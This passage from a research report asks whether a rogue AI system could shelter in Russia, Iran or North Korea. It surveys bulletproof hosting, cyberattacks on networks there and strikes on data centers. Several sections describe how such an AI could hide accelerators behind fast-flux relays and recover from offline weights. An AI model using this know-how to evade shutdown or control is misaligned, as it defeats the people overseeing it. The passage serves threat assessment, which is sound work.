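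The two countries differ more for an AI or criminal group without government protection. In Iran, it would lose its foreign connection whenever the authorities cut off general access to the global internet, unless it had a Starlink terminal or could borrow an approved user's access. The authorities reportedly cracked down on sharing approved access in March. A wired server in Russia is much more likely to stay connected, and the customer can choose among many hosting companies.

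## Russian bulletproof hosting and ransomware servers

Some Russian hosting companies keep criminal software online for years by ignoring complaints and police requests, and they advertise this as "bulletproof" hosting. Many of their customers spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. Ransomware hosted this way is the closest existing parallel to a harmful AI system that a state tolerates but does not run.

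In 2025 the United States and its allies sanctioned three bulletproof hosting companies based in Russia: Zservers in February, Aeza Group in July and Media Land in November. Many of the companies' servers were outside Russia.

### How a bulletproof host works

A hosting company can get its own network number and address blocks from a registry such as the RIPE NCC, or lease addresses from someone else. Complaints about an address usually go to the contact its holder has registered, so a host with its own addresses receives the complaints about its customers. According to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*, such a host can also rename itself and move the addresses to a new company with little interruption, unless the RIPE NCC intervenes.

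The host still has to buy transit from a carrier, which could cut it off. Many carriers argue that they should stay neutral about the traffic they carry. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, a study of a German carrier that connects several abusive networks, calls this argument a rationale for inaction.

Early bulletproof hosts kept their own machines in countries with weak cybercrime laws. Customers now mostly use virtual servers, each a share of a physical machine, often in ordinary companies' data centers, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). Resellers and shell companies stand between the criminal and the data center. This makes the hosts hard to block, because blocking their addresses may also affect law-abiding customers, as security agencies from six countries warned in a guide for internet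 companies, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S., International Partners Target Bulletproof Hosting Services* (2025).

Some hosts also sell "fast flux", a service that keeps changing which relay a customer's domain name leads to. Each relay passes visitors on to a hidden server. Police who seize one relay may find nothing of value on it, and the site stays online through the others.

Bulletproof hosts sometimes respond to complaints. In 2023 the two administrators of Zservers shut down an address after a Lebanese company complained, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) Sanctions Russian Ransomware Enabler Zservers* (2025). A host loses very little by closing one address, since it can give the customer another.

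Another host, Virtualine, whose domain the FBI seized in October 2026, boasted on a hackers' forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", as Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*.

### Three sanctioned companies

The table uses government notices, including the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* for Aeza and the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* for Media Land. Zservers' locations come from OFAC's list, as reported by ForkLog. Media Land's locations come from an indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes Resulting in More Than $62M*.

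| | Zservers | Aeza Group | Media Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Barnaul, Siberia | St. Petersburg | St. Petersburg |
| First sanctioned | 11 February 2025, by the US, UK and Australia | 1 July 2025, by the US | 19 November 2025, by the US, UK and Australia |
| Customers included | The ransomware groups LockBit and Conti | BianLian ransomware, password-stealing software, a drug market | The ransomware groups LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta |
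| Server locations | Russia, US, Bulgaria, Netherlands, Finland | Not given in the Treasury notice | Russia, China, Finland, Netherlands, US |

### Zservers

Zservers had been in business since 2011, according to the American sanctions entry reprinted in *US TREASURY REPORT* (2025). In 2022, Canadian police found a LockBit member controlling ransomware from an IP address leased from the company. The next year, a Russian criminal allegedly bought Zservers IP addresses for LockBit's chat servers, Tech Monitor reported.

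The day after the sanctions, Dutch police took 127 of the company's servers from a data center in Amsterdam. Warminsky reports in *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers used by sanctioned hosting* that the police had been investigating for a year because Zservers openly advertised that customers could commit crimes from its machines. The police announced no arrests. They kept the servers' contents as evidence, which may prove more useful than taking the hardware offline.

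The seizure did not close the company. Intel 471's *Zservers bulletproof hosting for crime* includes a screenshot of the company's website still online on 5 March, three weeks later, though this is weak evidence that its hosting servers were also running.

### Aeza Group

Aeza's customers included the operators of Meduza and Lumma, programs that steal passwords from infected computers. These operators used Aeza's servers to target American defense and technology companies, among others. Aeza's British branch, Aeza International, leased IP addresses to criminals.

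Aeza responded to the sanctions by starting to move its addresses from its own network, AS210644, to AS211522, which belonged to a company called Hypercore. The security company Silent Push saw the move begin in routing data on 20 July 2025, 19 days after the sanctions announcement. BGP records show both networks announcing one of the blocks, 83.147.192.0/24.

Such a move can leave the servers in the same racks while a different company's network announces their IP addresses. A bank or cloud provider that checked its customers against a sanctions list would not have found Hypercore on it.

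The US and Britain sanctioned Hypercore four months later. They also named Aeza's new director and said Aeza was relying on two other companies, Smart Digital Ideas and Datavice, according to SecurityWeek. Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025) reports that Britain added Aeza itself to its sanctions list at the same time. Aeza took less than three weeks to register a company and move addresses to it, so governments that respond by naming each new company will usually be late.

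### Media Land

Media Land's owner, Alexander Volosovik, sold hosting on criminal forums under the name Yalishanda. The indictment alleges that attacks using Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud caused more than $62 million in losses to victims, including banks, schools and hospitals, in 21 American states and several other countries.

Two months after the sanctions, the monitoring company Team Cymru examined a week of traffic from Media Land's network, AS206728. Its *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found that the network was still announcing about 2,048 IP addresses in late January 2026, twice as many as in North Korea's official range. The network was also hosting domain names that imitated delivery companies and scanning the internet for poorly protected devices.

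A Russian court case did more to disrupt the business. In late April a customer complained on a criminal forum that Volosovik's fast-flux service had been down for days, and the forum banned him. Intel 471 then found a court record dated 30 April showing that a Moscow court had put Volosovik under house arrest.

Intel 471 had been tracking 2,240 of his customers' domains, and checked them again in June:

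- 1,156 were still using Volosovik's known servers.
- 283 were active but had moved elsewhere, 84 of them to Cloudflare.
- 801 were no longer active.

Intel 471 says about 80% of the domains were still on the old servers, but that counts only domains active in June. About 52% of the original 2,240 were still there. Criminals often abandon phishing domains after a short time, so some of the 801 that disappeared would have done so anyway. The figure for Cloudflare is also hard to interpret because Cloudflare can relay visitors to a server at another company.

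More than a thousand domains kept working for weeks without the owner of their hosting service. A colleague may have taken over, or the servers may have kept running with nobody in charge. Former resellers began advertising their own services, and one of them charges $80 for a domain name on its fast-flux network.

The EU sanctioned Volosovik and both companies in July. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) lists addresses for ML.Cloud in Riga, Latvia, and Kazan, Russia.

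### The operation against LockBit

The ransomware group LockBit was a customer of both Zservers and Media Land. Its developers supplied ransomware and a website for publishing stolen files, and independent hackers called affiliates carried out the attacks for a share of the ransom. The group took more than $120 million from thousands of victims, according to the Associated Press (2025).

In February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over LockBit's website and its affiliates' control panel. Europol said the operation seized 34 servers in the Netherlands, Germany, Finland, France, Switzerland, Australia, the United States and Britain. Police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained LockBit's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys.

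LockBit had a new website running within a week, using backup servers that the police had not reached. But in May the National Crime Agency reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since the operation, and that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The agency was assessing its own operation after less than three months, and its attack figure covers only Britain. It also said that LockBit was exaggerating its recovery by listing old victims and other groups' victims on the new site, so counts of names on the site would overstate the group's activity.

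The loss of 34 servers cannot explain such a large fall. Affiliates had good reason to leave once the police had records of their activity, and they could join rival groups. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) then identified the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. The sanctions made it legally risky for American victims to pay a ransom. The group survived and released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025.

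An AI system run by one small group would be less vulnerable to this kind of operation, because it would not depend on hundreds of partners who could lose confidence in it.

### Suspects in Russia, servers in Europe

Russia rarely extradites its citizens, so Khoroshev and Volosovik are safe from foreign police only while they stay there. Italy, for example, arrested a Russian named Volkov and extradited him to the US, where a court sentenced him for hacking American companies and helping major cybercrime groups (U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian citizen sentenced prison hacking US companies and enabling major cybercrime groups* (2026)).

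Servers in Amsterdam have no such protection, because local police can enter the data center. European data centers still offer fast connections to European victims, plenty of capacity, and IP addresses that attract less suspicion than Russian ones.

The largest recent seizure involved Stark Industries, a host that appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. It became a major source of attacks on European websites. Its owners learned of the EU's planned sanctions from news reports about 12 days before the EU announced them in May 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) describes how Stark's assets moved to a new brand controlled by the Dutch company WorkTitans.

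The move worked for a year, until 18 May 2026, when Dutch investigators arrested the two men behind WorkTitans and its only internet provider, MIRhosting, and seized more than 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that customers received a message saying their data could not be recovered. One of the men, Andrey Nesterenko, denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions, and says the hardware changed hands before the sanctions appeared.

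The raids also affected people who had nothing to do with the attacks. Afterward, the European data center company nLighten switched off racks of servers without warning, and VPN services suffered a serious outage, according to BFM.ru's *VPN-сервисы испытали серьезный сбой из-за действий нидерландских властей* (2026).

Police can seize much less when the machines are in Russia. VPNCentral's *1,250+ C2 servers mapped across Russian hosting providers in new Hunt.io analysis* reports that the security company Hunt.io found 1,252 active servers controlling malicious software at 165 Russian providers in the first three months of 2026. That is fewer than eight per provider on average, so many of them are probably at ordinary hosting companies that unknowingly rented servers to criminals.

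### Protection, tolerance and arrests

The US State Department accuses Russia of offering "safe harbor for cybercriminals" (Bruce (2025), in *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*). Volosovik's career suggests that Russia at least tolerated them. Intel 471 had known his real name since 2017, and Media Land was a registered company with a street address in St. Petersburg, so Russian police could have found him easily.

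There is weaker evidence that the state protects these companies. Aeza hosted a pro-Russian propaganda operation called Doppelganger and a hacking group aligned with Russia, according to The Hacker News (2025). A government that benefits from a host has a reason to leave it alone, but the propagandists may have chosen Aeza for the same reasons as other customers. The EU and Britain say that Russia's security service, the FSB, coordinates both state and non-state hackers (Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026)). The US is offering up to $10 million for information on Media Land's links to foreign governments.

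Russia sometimes arrests bulletproof hosting operators. By July 2025 it had arrested two of Aeza's owners, Arsenii Penzev and Yurii Bozoyan, over BlackSprut, an online market that sold illegal drugs in Russia. The case against Volosovik concerns payment fraud. The reported accusations in these two cases don't involve ransomware attacks on foreigners.

Russia seems to tolerate these hosts conditionally, rather than fully protecting them or neglecting to police them. The authorities seem willing to ignore attacks on foreigners, but a host that causes trouble inside Russia can lose its freedom to operate. This interpretation rests on only two cases, however, and the official charges may not be the real reason for an arrest.

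### How far the comparison with AI goes

A ransomware group needs little computing power because the victim's own machines encrypt the files. The group's server sends short commands, stores stolen data and hosts a website. Almost any rented server can do this, and an operator with a backup can replace the server within hours.

The weights of an AI model are just as easy to back up, but the model also needs accelerators, which are expensive and slow to replace in Russia.

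Dutch police have seized nearly 1,200 servers from bulletproof hosts in three operations: the raids on Zservers and WorkTitans, and another that took about 250 machines (Daily Security Review's *Dutch Police Dismantle Bulletproof Hosting Platform Used by Cybercriminals*). The market survived because ordinary servers are plentiful. Russia would find it harder to absorb a similar loss of AI servers, because the 1,111 that came through Shreya hold almost half of the country's accelerators, even by the high estimate.

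An AI operator would also have a harder choice of location. Accelerators are easier to rent in Europe, but the police can seize them. Foreign police cannot reach accelerators in Russia, but few are available to rent there, and large companies probably control most of them. An operator could probably rent a single server that is safe from seizure, but could not easily rent thousands of accelerators that are.

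Bulletproof hosting would be more useful for hiding an AI system than for running it. AI agents send so little text that a cheap relay can carry it. The accelerators could sit in an ordinary Russian data center, with no public address, and send all their traffic through fast-flux relays in other countries. Victims would see only the relays, and police could seize those without stopping the model.

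It is unclear whether any bulletproof host rents out AI chips. Neither the Treasury notice on Aeza nor the EU notice on Media Land mentions them, and Intel 471's 2026 study of the market describes virtual servers, domain names and proxies but not AI chips. This is weak evidence that none do, because the investigators were looking for malicious software rather than AI chips. A host that already uses shell companies to rent virtual servers could rent GPU servers the same way and sublet them. It would probably have to keep its orders small, since a cloud company has more reason to check a customer who wants hundreds of expensive chips.

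Russia's tolerance of cybercriminals might not extend to an AI system outside anyone's control either. Criminals can avoid Russian victims and make informal deals with officials, but such a system might do neither. The Russian police could shut down a data center in Moscow as easily as the Dutch police did in Amsterdam.

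## Cyber operations that disrupted networks in the three states

Foreign police cannot enter data centers in Russia, Iran or North Korea, but hackers have disrupted networks in all three countries. The attackers include governments, activist groups and a man in Florida. Most victims restored some services within days. Losses were worst when attackers erased backups as well as working systems.

How a network recovers from an attack depends on the kind of damage. An attacker can block ordinary traffic by flooding a network with unwanted data, but the machines are unharmed and work normally once the flood stops. Wiping erases a machine's data and software, so the owner has to clean it and reload everything from a backup. If the attacker destroys the hardware, the owner has to buy more, but none of the operations below is confirmed to have done this. Attackers and victims often call a server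 "destroyed" when someone has only wiped it.

### North Korea's outages

In November 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures and released gigabytes of its files. The US government blamed North Korea. A month later, North Korea's internet connection became unreliable over a weekend and failed completely on Monday 22 December. The monitoring company Dyn timed that outage at 9 hours and 31 minutes, and another began the next day (Keneally, 2014, *North Korean Internet Crashes for Second Time in Two Days*). CAIDA's *North Korean Internet outages observed* (2014) shows the same instability in BGP records for Star's four routes.

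The cause of North Korea's 2014 outage is still unknown. Routes disappear from BGP in much the same way whether an attacker floods the link, a router loses power or the carrier disconnects its customer. OODA Loop's *North Korea's Internet links restored amid U.S. hacking dispute* (2014) reports that Dyn considered both a technical fault and an attack possible, and that US officials denied any involvement. Groups such as Lizard Squad and Gator League made rival claims that nobody could check. Associated Press' *NKorea outage a case study in online uncertainties* (2014) describes similar connection problems in North Korea in March 2013, which lasted for most of a day and a half. Pyongyang blamed Washington, but the cause was never publicly confirmed.

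The next known operation targeted the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military spy agency. The Washington Post reported on 30 September 2017 that the US had flooded the bureau's servers to keep its hackers off the internet. SecurityWeek noted that the effects were temporary and not destructive, although some of the hackers complained that the attack interfered with their work. The Post's report is almost the only source, and an attack on one agency's servers might not show up in routing records. *America the Meek*, an article by the security company Cybereason, likened the operation to a prank. The practical effect was probably small, because many North Korean hackers work from China and other countries.

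By January 2022 North Korea had a second carrier, but the country's websites still went offline repeatedly. Team Cymru's *Insights into North Korean 'Internet Outages'* examined traffic to Star's 1,024 addresses and found a series of outages, including one that affected the state news agency KCNA. Junade Ali, a researcher monitoring the country's networks, saw important routers fail at times but did not know who was responsible.

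The attacker was Alejandro Caceres, an American security researcher who called himself P4x. North Korean hackers had tried to steal his hacking tools a year earlier, and he retaliated from his home in Florida after the FBI took no action, according to Xataka On. The evidence that he was responsible is mainly his own account, but independent measurements confirm the outages.

### Why a small network is easy to flood

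To disrupt a network, a flood of traffic only has to exceed the capacity of the narrowest point on the route. If a link can carry 1 gigabit a second and 10 arrive, the router has to discard nine-tenths of the traffic, and it cannot easily tell which packets are genuine. Most genuine requests therefore fail, even when they are repeated.

To disconnect a country with thousands of foreign links, an attacker would have to flood a large share of them, but North Korea had only one carrier in 2014. Computerworld's *Garden-variety DDoS attack knocks North Korea off the Internet* quotes a security specialist who called countries with a single provider and few addresses "easy prey". North Korea has since added a second carrier, but this does not help when a flood overloads the routers behind both links.

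P4x told WIRED, in *North Korea Hacked Him. So He Took Down Its Internet* (2022), that his flooding attacks had at times disrupted every website hosted in the country but had not stopped North Koreans from connecting to sites abroad. An AI agent in Pyongyang could therefore have kept working during the attacks.

An attacker also needs an address to send the flood to, and servers on the Kwangmyong intranet have no address that foreigners can reach. The outages show how fragile North Korea's public websites are, but they provide almost no evidence of how hard it would be to stop a model running on a domestic server.

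### Bank Sepah and Nobitex

On 17 June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel, a group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays Iran's military personnel. The next day it claimed an attack on Nobitex, the country's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Both institutions confirmed that they had been attacked, as did another bank, Pasargad.

Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) summarizes the best account of the damage, by Hamidreza Amouzegar, an engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks. Sepah's main data center went offline, and its stored data appeared to be corrupted. Engineers tried to switch to the bank's backup site but found the same damage there.

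Pasargad recovered faster than Sepah because it had already installed Dotin's emergency system, a data center that fits in a suitcase. It restored limited services by early 19 June. Sepah had to rebuild its systems from partial offline backups, and basic card payments returned by 20 June. According to Amouzegar, Sepah fully recovered on 27 June.

That last date is doubtful. On 29 June, Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target Sepah, Pasargad* reported that online banking, mobile banking and cash machines were still largely out of service. It also cited an Iranian news site's claim that malware inside Sepah was preventing the bank from restoring backups. Amouzegar may have meant that the core systems were working again. His company sells the suitcase, so he also had a reason to present the rescue as a success.

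Outsiders could check the Nobitex attack more easily because cryptocurrency transfers are public. bne IntelliNews' *Iran cryptocurrency exchange loses $81mn in hacker attack* (2025) gives an early figure of $81.7 million, based on transfers spotted by a blockchain investigator. Later reports put the loss at about $90 million. The attackers sent the coins to addresses containing messages. Probably nobody holds the keys to those addresses, so the money was in effect destroyed and could not be restored from a backup.

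Predatory Sparrow's identity is less clear. An analyst at Elliptic told Fortune (2025) that others had repeatedly linked the group to Israeli operatives. SecurityWeek describes it as a hacktivist group linked to a 2021 attack that shut down 4,000 Iranian gas stations and a 2022 attack on a steel company. The scale of the attacks and their timing during the war make Israeli involvement plausible but don't prove that the Israeli government ordered them.

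### The first hours of the 2026 war

American and Israeli cyber operations accompanied the airstrikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks, according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that he did not explain what Cyber Command had done.

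Press reports give more detail about Israel's part. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. Another operation disrupted mobile phones near the compound of Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, so that his guards could not receive a warning. Shortly after the bombing began, someone used a popular prayer app to send Iranians messages urging them to resist the government.

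About four hours into the attack, Iran imposed its own internet shutdown. Uren argues that this limits what cyber operations can achieve in a war, because the more effective they are, the more likely the victim is to disconnect. The shutdown also makes Caine's claim very hard to test, because outside observers can see that traffic collapsed but can't easily tell how much of the disruption came from Cyber Command and how much from Tehran.

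*Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that intelligence gathering was likely to matter as much as disruption. This could mean that foreign hackers are more useful for locating an AI data center than for shutting down its machines.

### The Internet Research Agency, Nodex and Aeroflot

The best-known American operation against a Russian organization was also brief. In November 2018, Cyber Command blocked the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online to spread political messages. The block covered the midterm elections and the period immediately afterward, according to The Washington Times (2019). Unnamed US officials described the operation to the Washington Post, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) also carried the story.

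Russian accounts partly agree. Global Voices reported that RIA FAN, a media outlet linked to the agency, confirmed the attack but mocked it, and that BBC Russian's sources inside the agency said the Americans had wiped the servers of its US department. If the sources are right, the operation did more than block traffic. Either way, its purpose was limited to keeping the agency quiet around an election, and a few days were enough for that.

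Since the invasion of Ukraine, most of the known attackers of Russian networks have been pro-Ukrainian groups. One of them, the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, attacked Nodex, an internet provider in St. Petersburg, in January 2025. The group claimed to have wiped the company's systems and left it "empty equipment without backups". Nodex confirmed that its network had been "destroyed", and the monitoring service NetBlocks recorded a collapse in its connectivity at midnight on 7 January, according to The Record's *Russian internet provider confirms its network was 'destroyed' following attack* (2025).

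However, the claim about backups was wrong or at least exaggerated. Cyber Daily reported that Nodex told customers it was restoring the network from backup copies. The equipment had evidently survived, since Nodex brought back the core of the network first and then began reconfiguring switches that had been reset, according to Security Affairs' *Ukrainian Cyber Alliance destroyed the connectivity of Russian ISP Nodex*. SC Media UK's *Russian ISP Points Finger at Ukraine Over Destructive Attack* reported that the server that assigns customers their IP addresses was running again by Wednesday 8 January, and that Nodex thought many customers should be back online.

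A cyberattack hit Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, on 28 July 2025. Two groups, Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, said they had destroyed around 7,000 servers. Flight trackers counted at least 42 cancellations by late that morning, according to The Moscow Times. Aeroflot canceled another 53 flights the next morning but said by the afternoon that its schedule was back to normal, Meduza (2025) reported. Experts put the loss at 259 million rubles, or about $3 million.

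The flight data do not show how many of Aeroflot's servers the attackers wiped. An airline that had to rebuild 7,000 servers would probably need more than a day and a half to restore its schedule, but Aeroflot could have flown with only a small share of its systems working.

### Beget

Probably the most significant attack of 2026 hit Beget, one of Russia's largest hosting companies, on the night of 1–2 November. The attackers got into the central systems Beget used to manage its servers and ran programs that erased data. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget* that they wiped the company's cloud, including customers' virtual servers and stored files. Beget had to inspect more than 1,000 machines by hand.

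Beget's estimate of the damage got worse during the week. It first said it had lost complete images of the virtual servers but still had backups of their files. On 6 November it admitted it could provide those backups to only half of the affected customers, according to SecurityLab's *Бэкапы уцелели только у половины* (2026). Even the surviving backups were hard to use because the attackers had damaged the records of which files belonged to whom. By comparison, *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that drone strikes permanently destroyed 2.84% of customer data at Yandex.

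Recovery depended mostly on how closely a machine was tied to the central system. Customers who managed their own dedicated servers had them back on 2 November. By 5 November, Beget had restored 60% of its shared hosting servers, but only 40% of the dedicated servers it managed for customers. It was still rebuilding the cloud almost from scratch on 8 November, according to Савенко (2026), in *Beget восстанавливает сайты после кибератаки, но часть данных уже потеряна*.

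No group had claimed the attack by 4 November, and Beget would not disclose how the attackers got in. Ukraine and its supporters had a motive, since the EU had sanctioned Beget earlier in the year for serving Russian occupation authorities and defense companies. But pro-Ukrainian groups usually advertise their successes, and criminals or a former employee could have done the same damage.

A week later another hosting company, ESTT, was attacked with file-encrypting malware, according to The Moscow Times' *Cyberattack Disrupts Russian Web Hosting Provider ESTT* (2026). In October a group called BO Team said it had disabled more than 15,000 devices at SkyNet, an internet provider in St. Petersburg. SkyNet acknowledged only a flood of traffic, and customers were still reporting problems a week after it began, according to *Russian internet provider SkyNet reports outages after cyberattack claimed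 by Ukrainian hackers* (Antoniuk, 2026). Either a long flood or thousands of disabled devices could explain those problems.

### Recovery times compared

The table lists the main operations in order of date. "Claimed" means that the group named itself as the attacker.

| Target | Attacker | Effect | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's internet link, December 2014 | Unknown, possibly no one | Traffic stopped | 9.5 hours, then more outages |
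| North Korean military hackers, 2017 | US, according to press reports | Traffic blocked | Unknown, but temporary |
| Internet Research Agency, November 2018 | US, according to unnamed officials | Traffic blocked, servers reportedly wiped | Probably days |
| North Korean websites, January 2022 | Alejandro Caceres, by his own account | Traffic blocked | Repeated outages over about two weeks |
| Nodex, January 2025 | Ukrainian Cyber Alliance (claimed) | Network equipment wiped | One to two days for many customers |
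| Bank Sepah, June 2025 | Predatory Sparrow (claimed) | Data wiped at main and backup sites | 3 days for card payments, at least 10 for the rest |
| Nobitex, June 2025 | Predatory Sparrow (claimed) | $82–90 million in cryptocurrency destroyed | Money lost for good |
| Aeroflot, July 2025 | Silent Crow and Cyber Partisans (claimed) | Flights canceled, servers reportedly wiped | Under two days for the schedule, according to the airline |
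| Iranian communications, February–March 2026 | US and Israel | Phones and sensors disrupted | Unknown |
| Beget, November 2026 | Unknown | Cloud and many backups wiped | Hours for some servers, over six days for the cloud, some data lost for good |

The table includes only operations that became public, often because the attacker wanted publicity or the victim had angry customers. A government that quietly disabled a military computer would have good reason to say nothing, and so would the victim. The table therefore cannot show how well the best hackers could do against a secret AI site.

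### Attacking a model with offline backups

Suppose hackers wiped all 90 servers at a site running a thousand AI agents, but the operator kept the model's weights on a disk in a drawer. The compressed weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up at least 800 GB. At 500 MB a second, reading them from the disk would take:

800,000 MB ÷ 500 MB per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Cleaning the servers would take longer. If five technicians each needed an hour per server, they would finish in 18 hours. The site could be working again in a day or two, roughly how long Nodex took to get many of its customers back online.

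An AI model is easier to restore than a bank's records. Bank Sepah needed an up-to-date record of every account, and by Amouzegar's estimate one lost day meant more than 30 million missing transactions. A model's weights do not change while it runs, so a year-old copy works as well as a new one. The operator would lose the agents' notes, stolen passwords and unfinished work unless it had backed those up too. That might set back a hacking campaign by weeks, but the operator could still start another.

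A backup only helps if attackers can't reach it. Sepah had a second site, and Beget kept its backups on separate servers, but attackers damaged both. An AI operator whose backups were also within reach could probably download an open-weight model again, but a stolen closed model or one with secret modifications would be much harder to replace.

Attackers could also slow the recovery. Malicious software left on the machines might erase the restored model, and an operator who did not know how the hackers got in would risk a second attack as soon as the servers were back. Repeated attacks might keep a site unreliable for months. But each attack also gives the operator a chance to find and fix the weak point, or to disconnect the site.

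Destroying the accelerators would have a much longer effect, since Russia and Iran struggle to replace them. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges shows that software can sometimes break machinery, but it took years of preparation and exploited the particular way centrifuges work. None of the operations in the table is evidence that hackers could do the same to a room of AI servers.

Cyber operations are therefore more useful for gaining time than for stopping a model permanently. A day's interruption could matter a great deal if an AI system were attacking hospitals or power grids, because defenders could use the time to fix their systems. It would hardly matter if the model were helping engineers design a weapon over several months.

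### Retaliation, misattribution and harm to civilians

Iran has a long record of cyberattacks abroad. RUSI lists operations against the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the Las Vegas Sands casino company in 2014 and the Albanian government in 2022. In the first days of the 2026 war, Jordan said it had stopped an attack from Iran on its strategic food reserves. Iran's internet shutdown may have limited its hackers, but sympathizers abroad could still act, with less control from Tehran.

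A victim may also retaliate against the wrong party. Caceres' attacks coincided with a series of North Korean missile tests, so Pyongyang could easily have concluded that the US government was responsible. It had blamed Washington in 2013 without publishing proof. According to RUSI, Iranian state hackers have posed as independent activists. This makes a government's denials harder to believe even when they are true. Such a mistake would be most dangerous if the victim were North Korea or Russia, which both have nuclear weapons.

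Civilians bear much of the damage. Sepah pays soldiers, but its ordinary customers also lost the use of their cards and cash machines during a war. The Beget attack hit small online shops, a city government's website and a national system for labeling products. A solar observatory's website that publishes space weather information went down at the same time.

An attack on an AI system could have similar side effects, because most of the known accelerators in Iran and Russia belong to universities, banks and cloud companies. A hacker with access to the right server could delete one customer's model without affecting the others, but one with access only to the central management system, as at Beget, might have to either wipe the whole site or do nothing.

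## Military strikes on data centers in Iran and Russia

In April 2026, a US-Israeli airstrike destroyed servers at a university in Tehran. In October, Ukrainian drones hit data centers in Russia belonging to Yandex and Sber. The attacks interrupted services and permanently erased some data. There is no confirmation that they destroyed many AI accelerators.

### Sharif University of Technology

An airstrike early on 6 April hit the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University of Technology, which had helped build Iran's national AI platform. In an open letter (Sharif University of Technology, 2026), the university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. An economics professor told visiting AP journalists that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's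 Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Classes had already moved online, and nobody reported any casualties.

Tajrishy told reporters at the site that Sharif had spent two years training AI models in Persian and provided services to hundreds of companies. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning* reports that the authorities described one of the ruined buildings as an AI center that housed critical databases. The data center also supported the national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*. Reporters saw the damage, but the information about what the buildings contained comes mostly from Iranian officials.

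None of these reports gives a number of accelerators. In June Tajrishy put the university's war damage at about $48.8 million, according to Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди*. At $780,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the world price, that sum would buy about 62 servers, or roughly 500 chips. The number of chips lost was probably far smaller, since the estimate presumably also covers buildings and ordinary equipment. Officials had planned to put the first national GPU farm at a university, so the strike may have hit the farm, but no public report confirms this. Iran's best-documented H200s were at a different university, Amirkabir.

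Israel had said it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, which it claimed the army and the Revolutionary Guards were using. But a day after the strike, Al Jazeera reported that neither Israel nor the United States had given an official reason for hitting the country's main universities. Business Today's *Why Iran's Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) cites unnamed reports that the target may have been computing for defense research. Tajrishy believes the attackers wanted to stop Iran from developing AI. Sharif was one of more than 30 universities affected by then. The other targets included a photonics laboratory and a satellite laboratory, so AI may have been one part of a wider campaign against Iranian research.

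The center's location was public. An Iranian news agency accused Ali Sharifi Zarchi, a dissident former professor, of leaking the coordinates. He replied that the center was marked on Google Maps.

Sharif had recovered enough by late November to open the energy AI center that Press TV reported, but there is no public account of how much of the lost data or computing it has restored.

### The drone strikes on Yandex and Sber

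Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, was the first Russian data center to burn, on the night of 7–8 October. It is on the site of the Sasta machine-tool plant. NASA's fire-monitoring maps showed a fire there shortly after 2 a.m., according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex confirmed that drones had started the fire, but the Russian news agency Interfax replaced the mention of a drone attack with "an incident" when it published the company's statement.

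Drones hit a second Yandex site, in Kaluga, on 9 October, and a third, in Vladimir, that weekend. Yandex said the Kaluga strike had completely disabled "several modules" (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down entirely. People had trouble using email, ordering taxis and paying through Yandex (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). Some of the company's voice assistants and smart-home devices stopped working.

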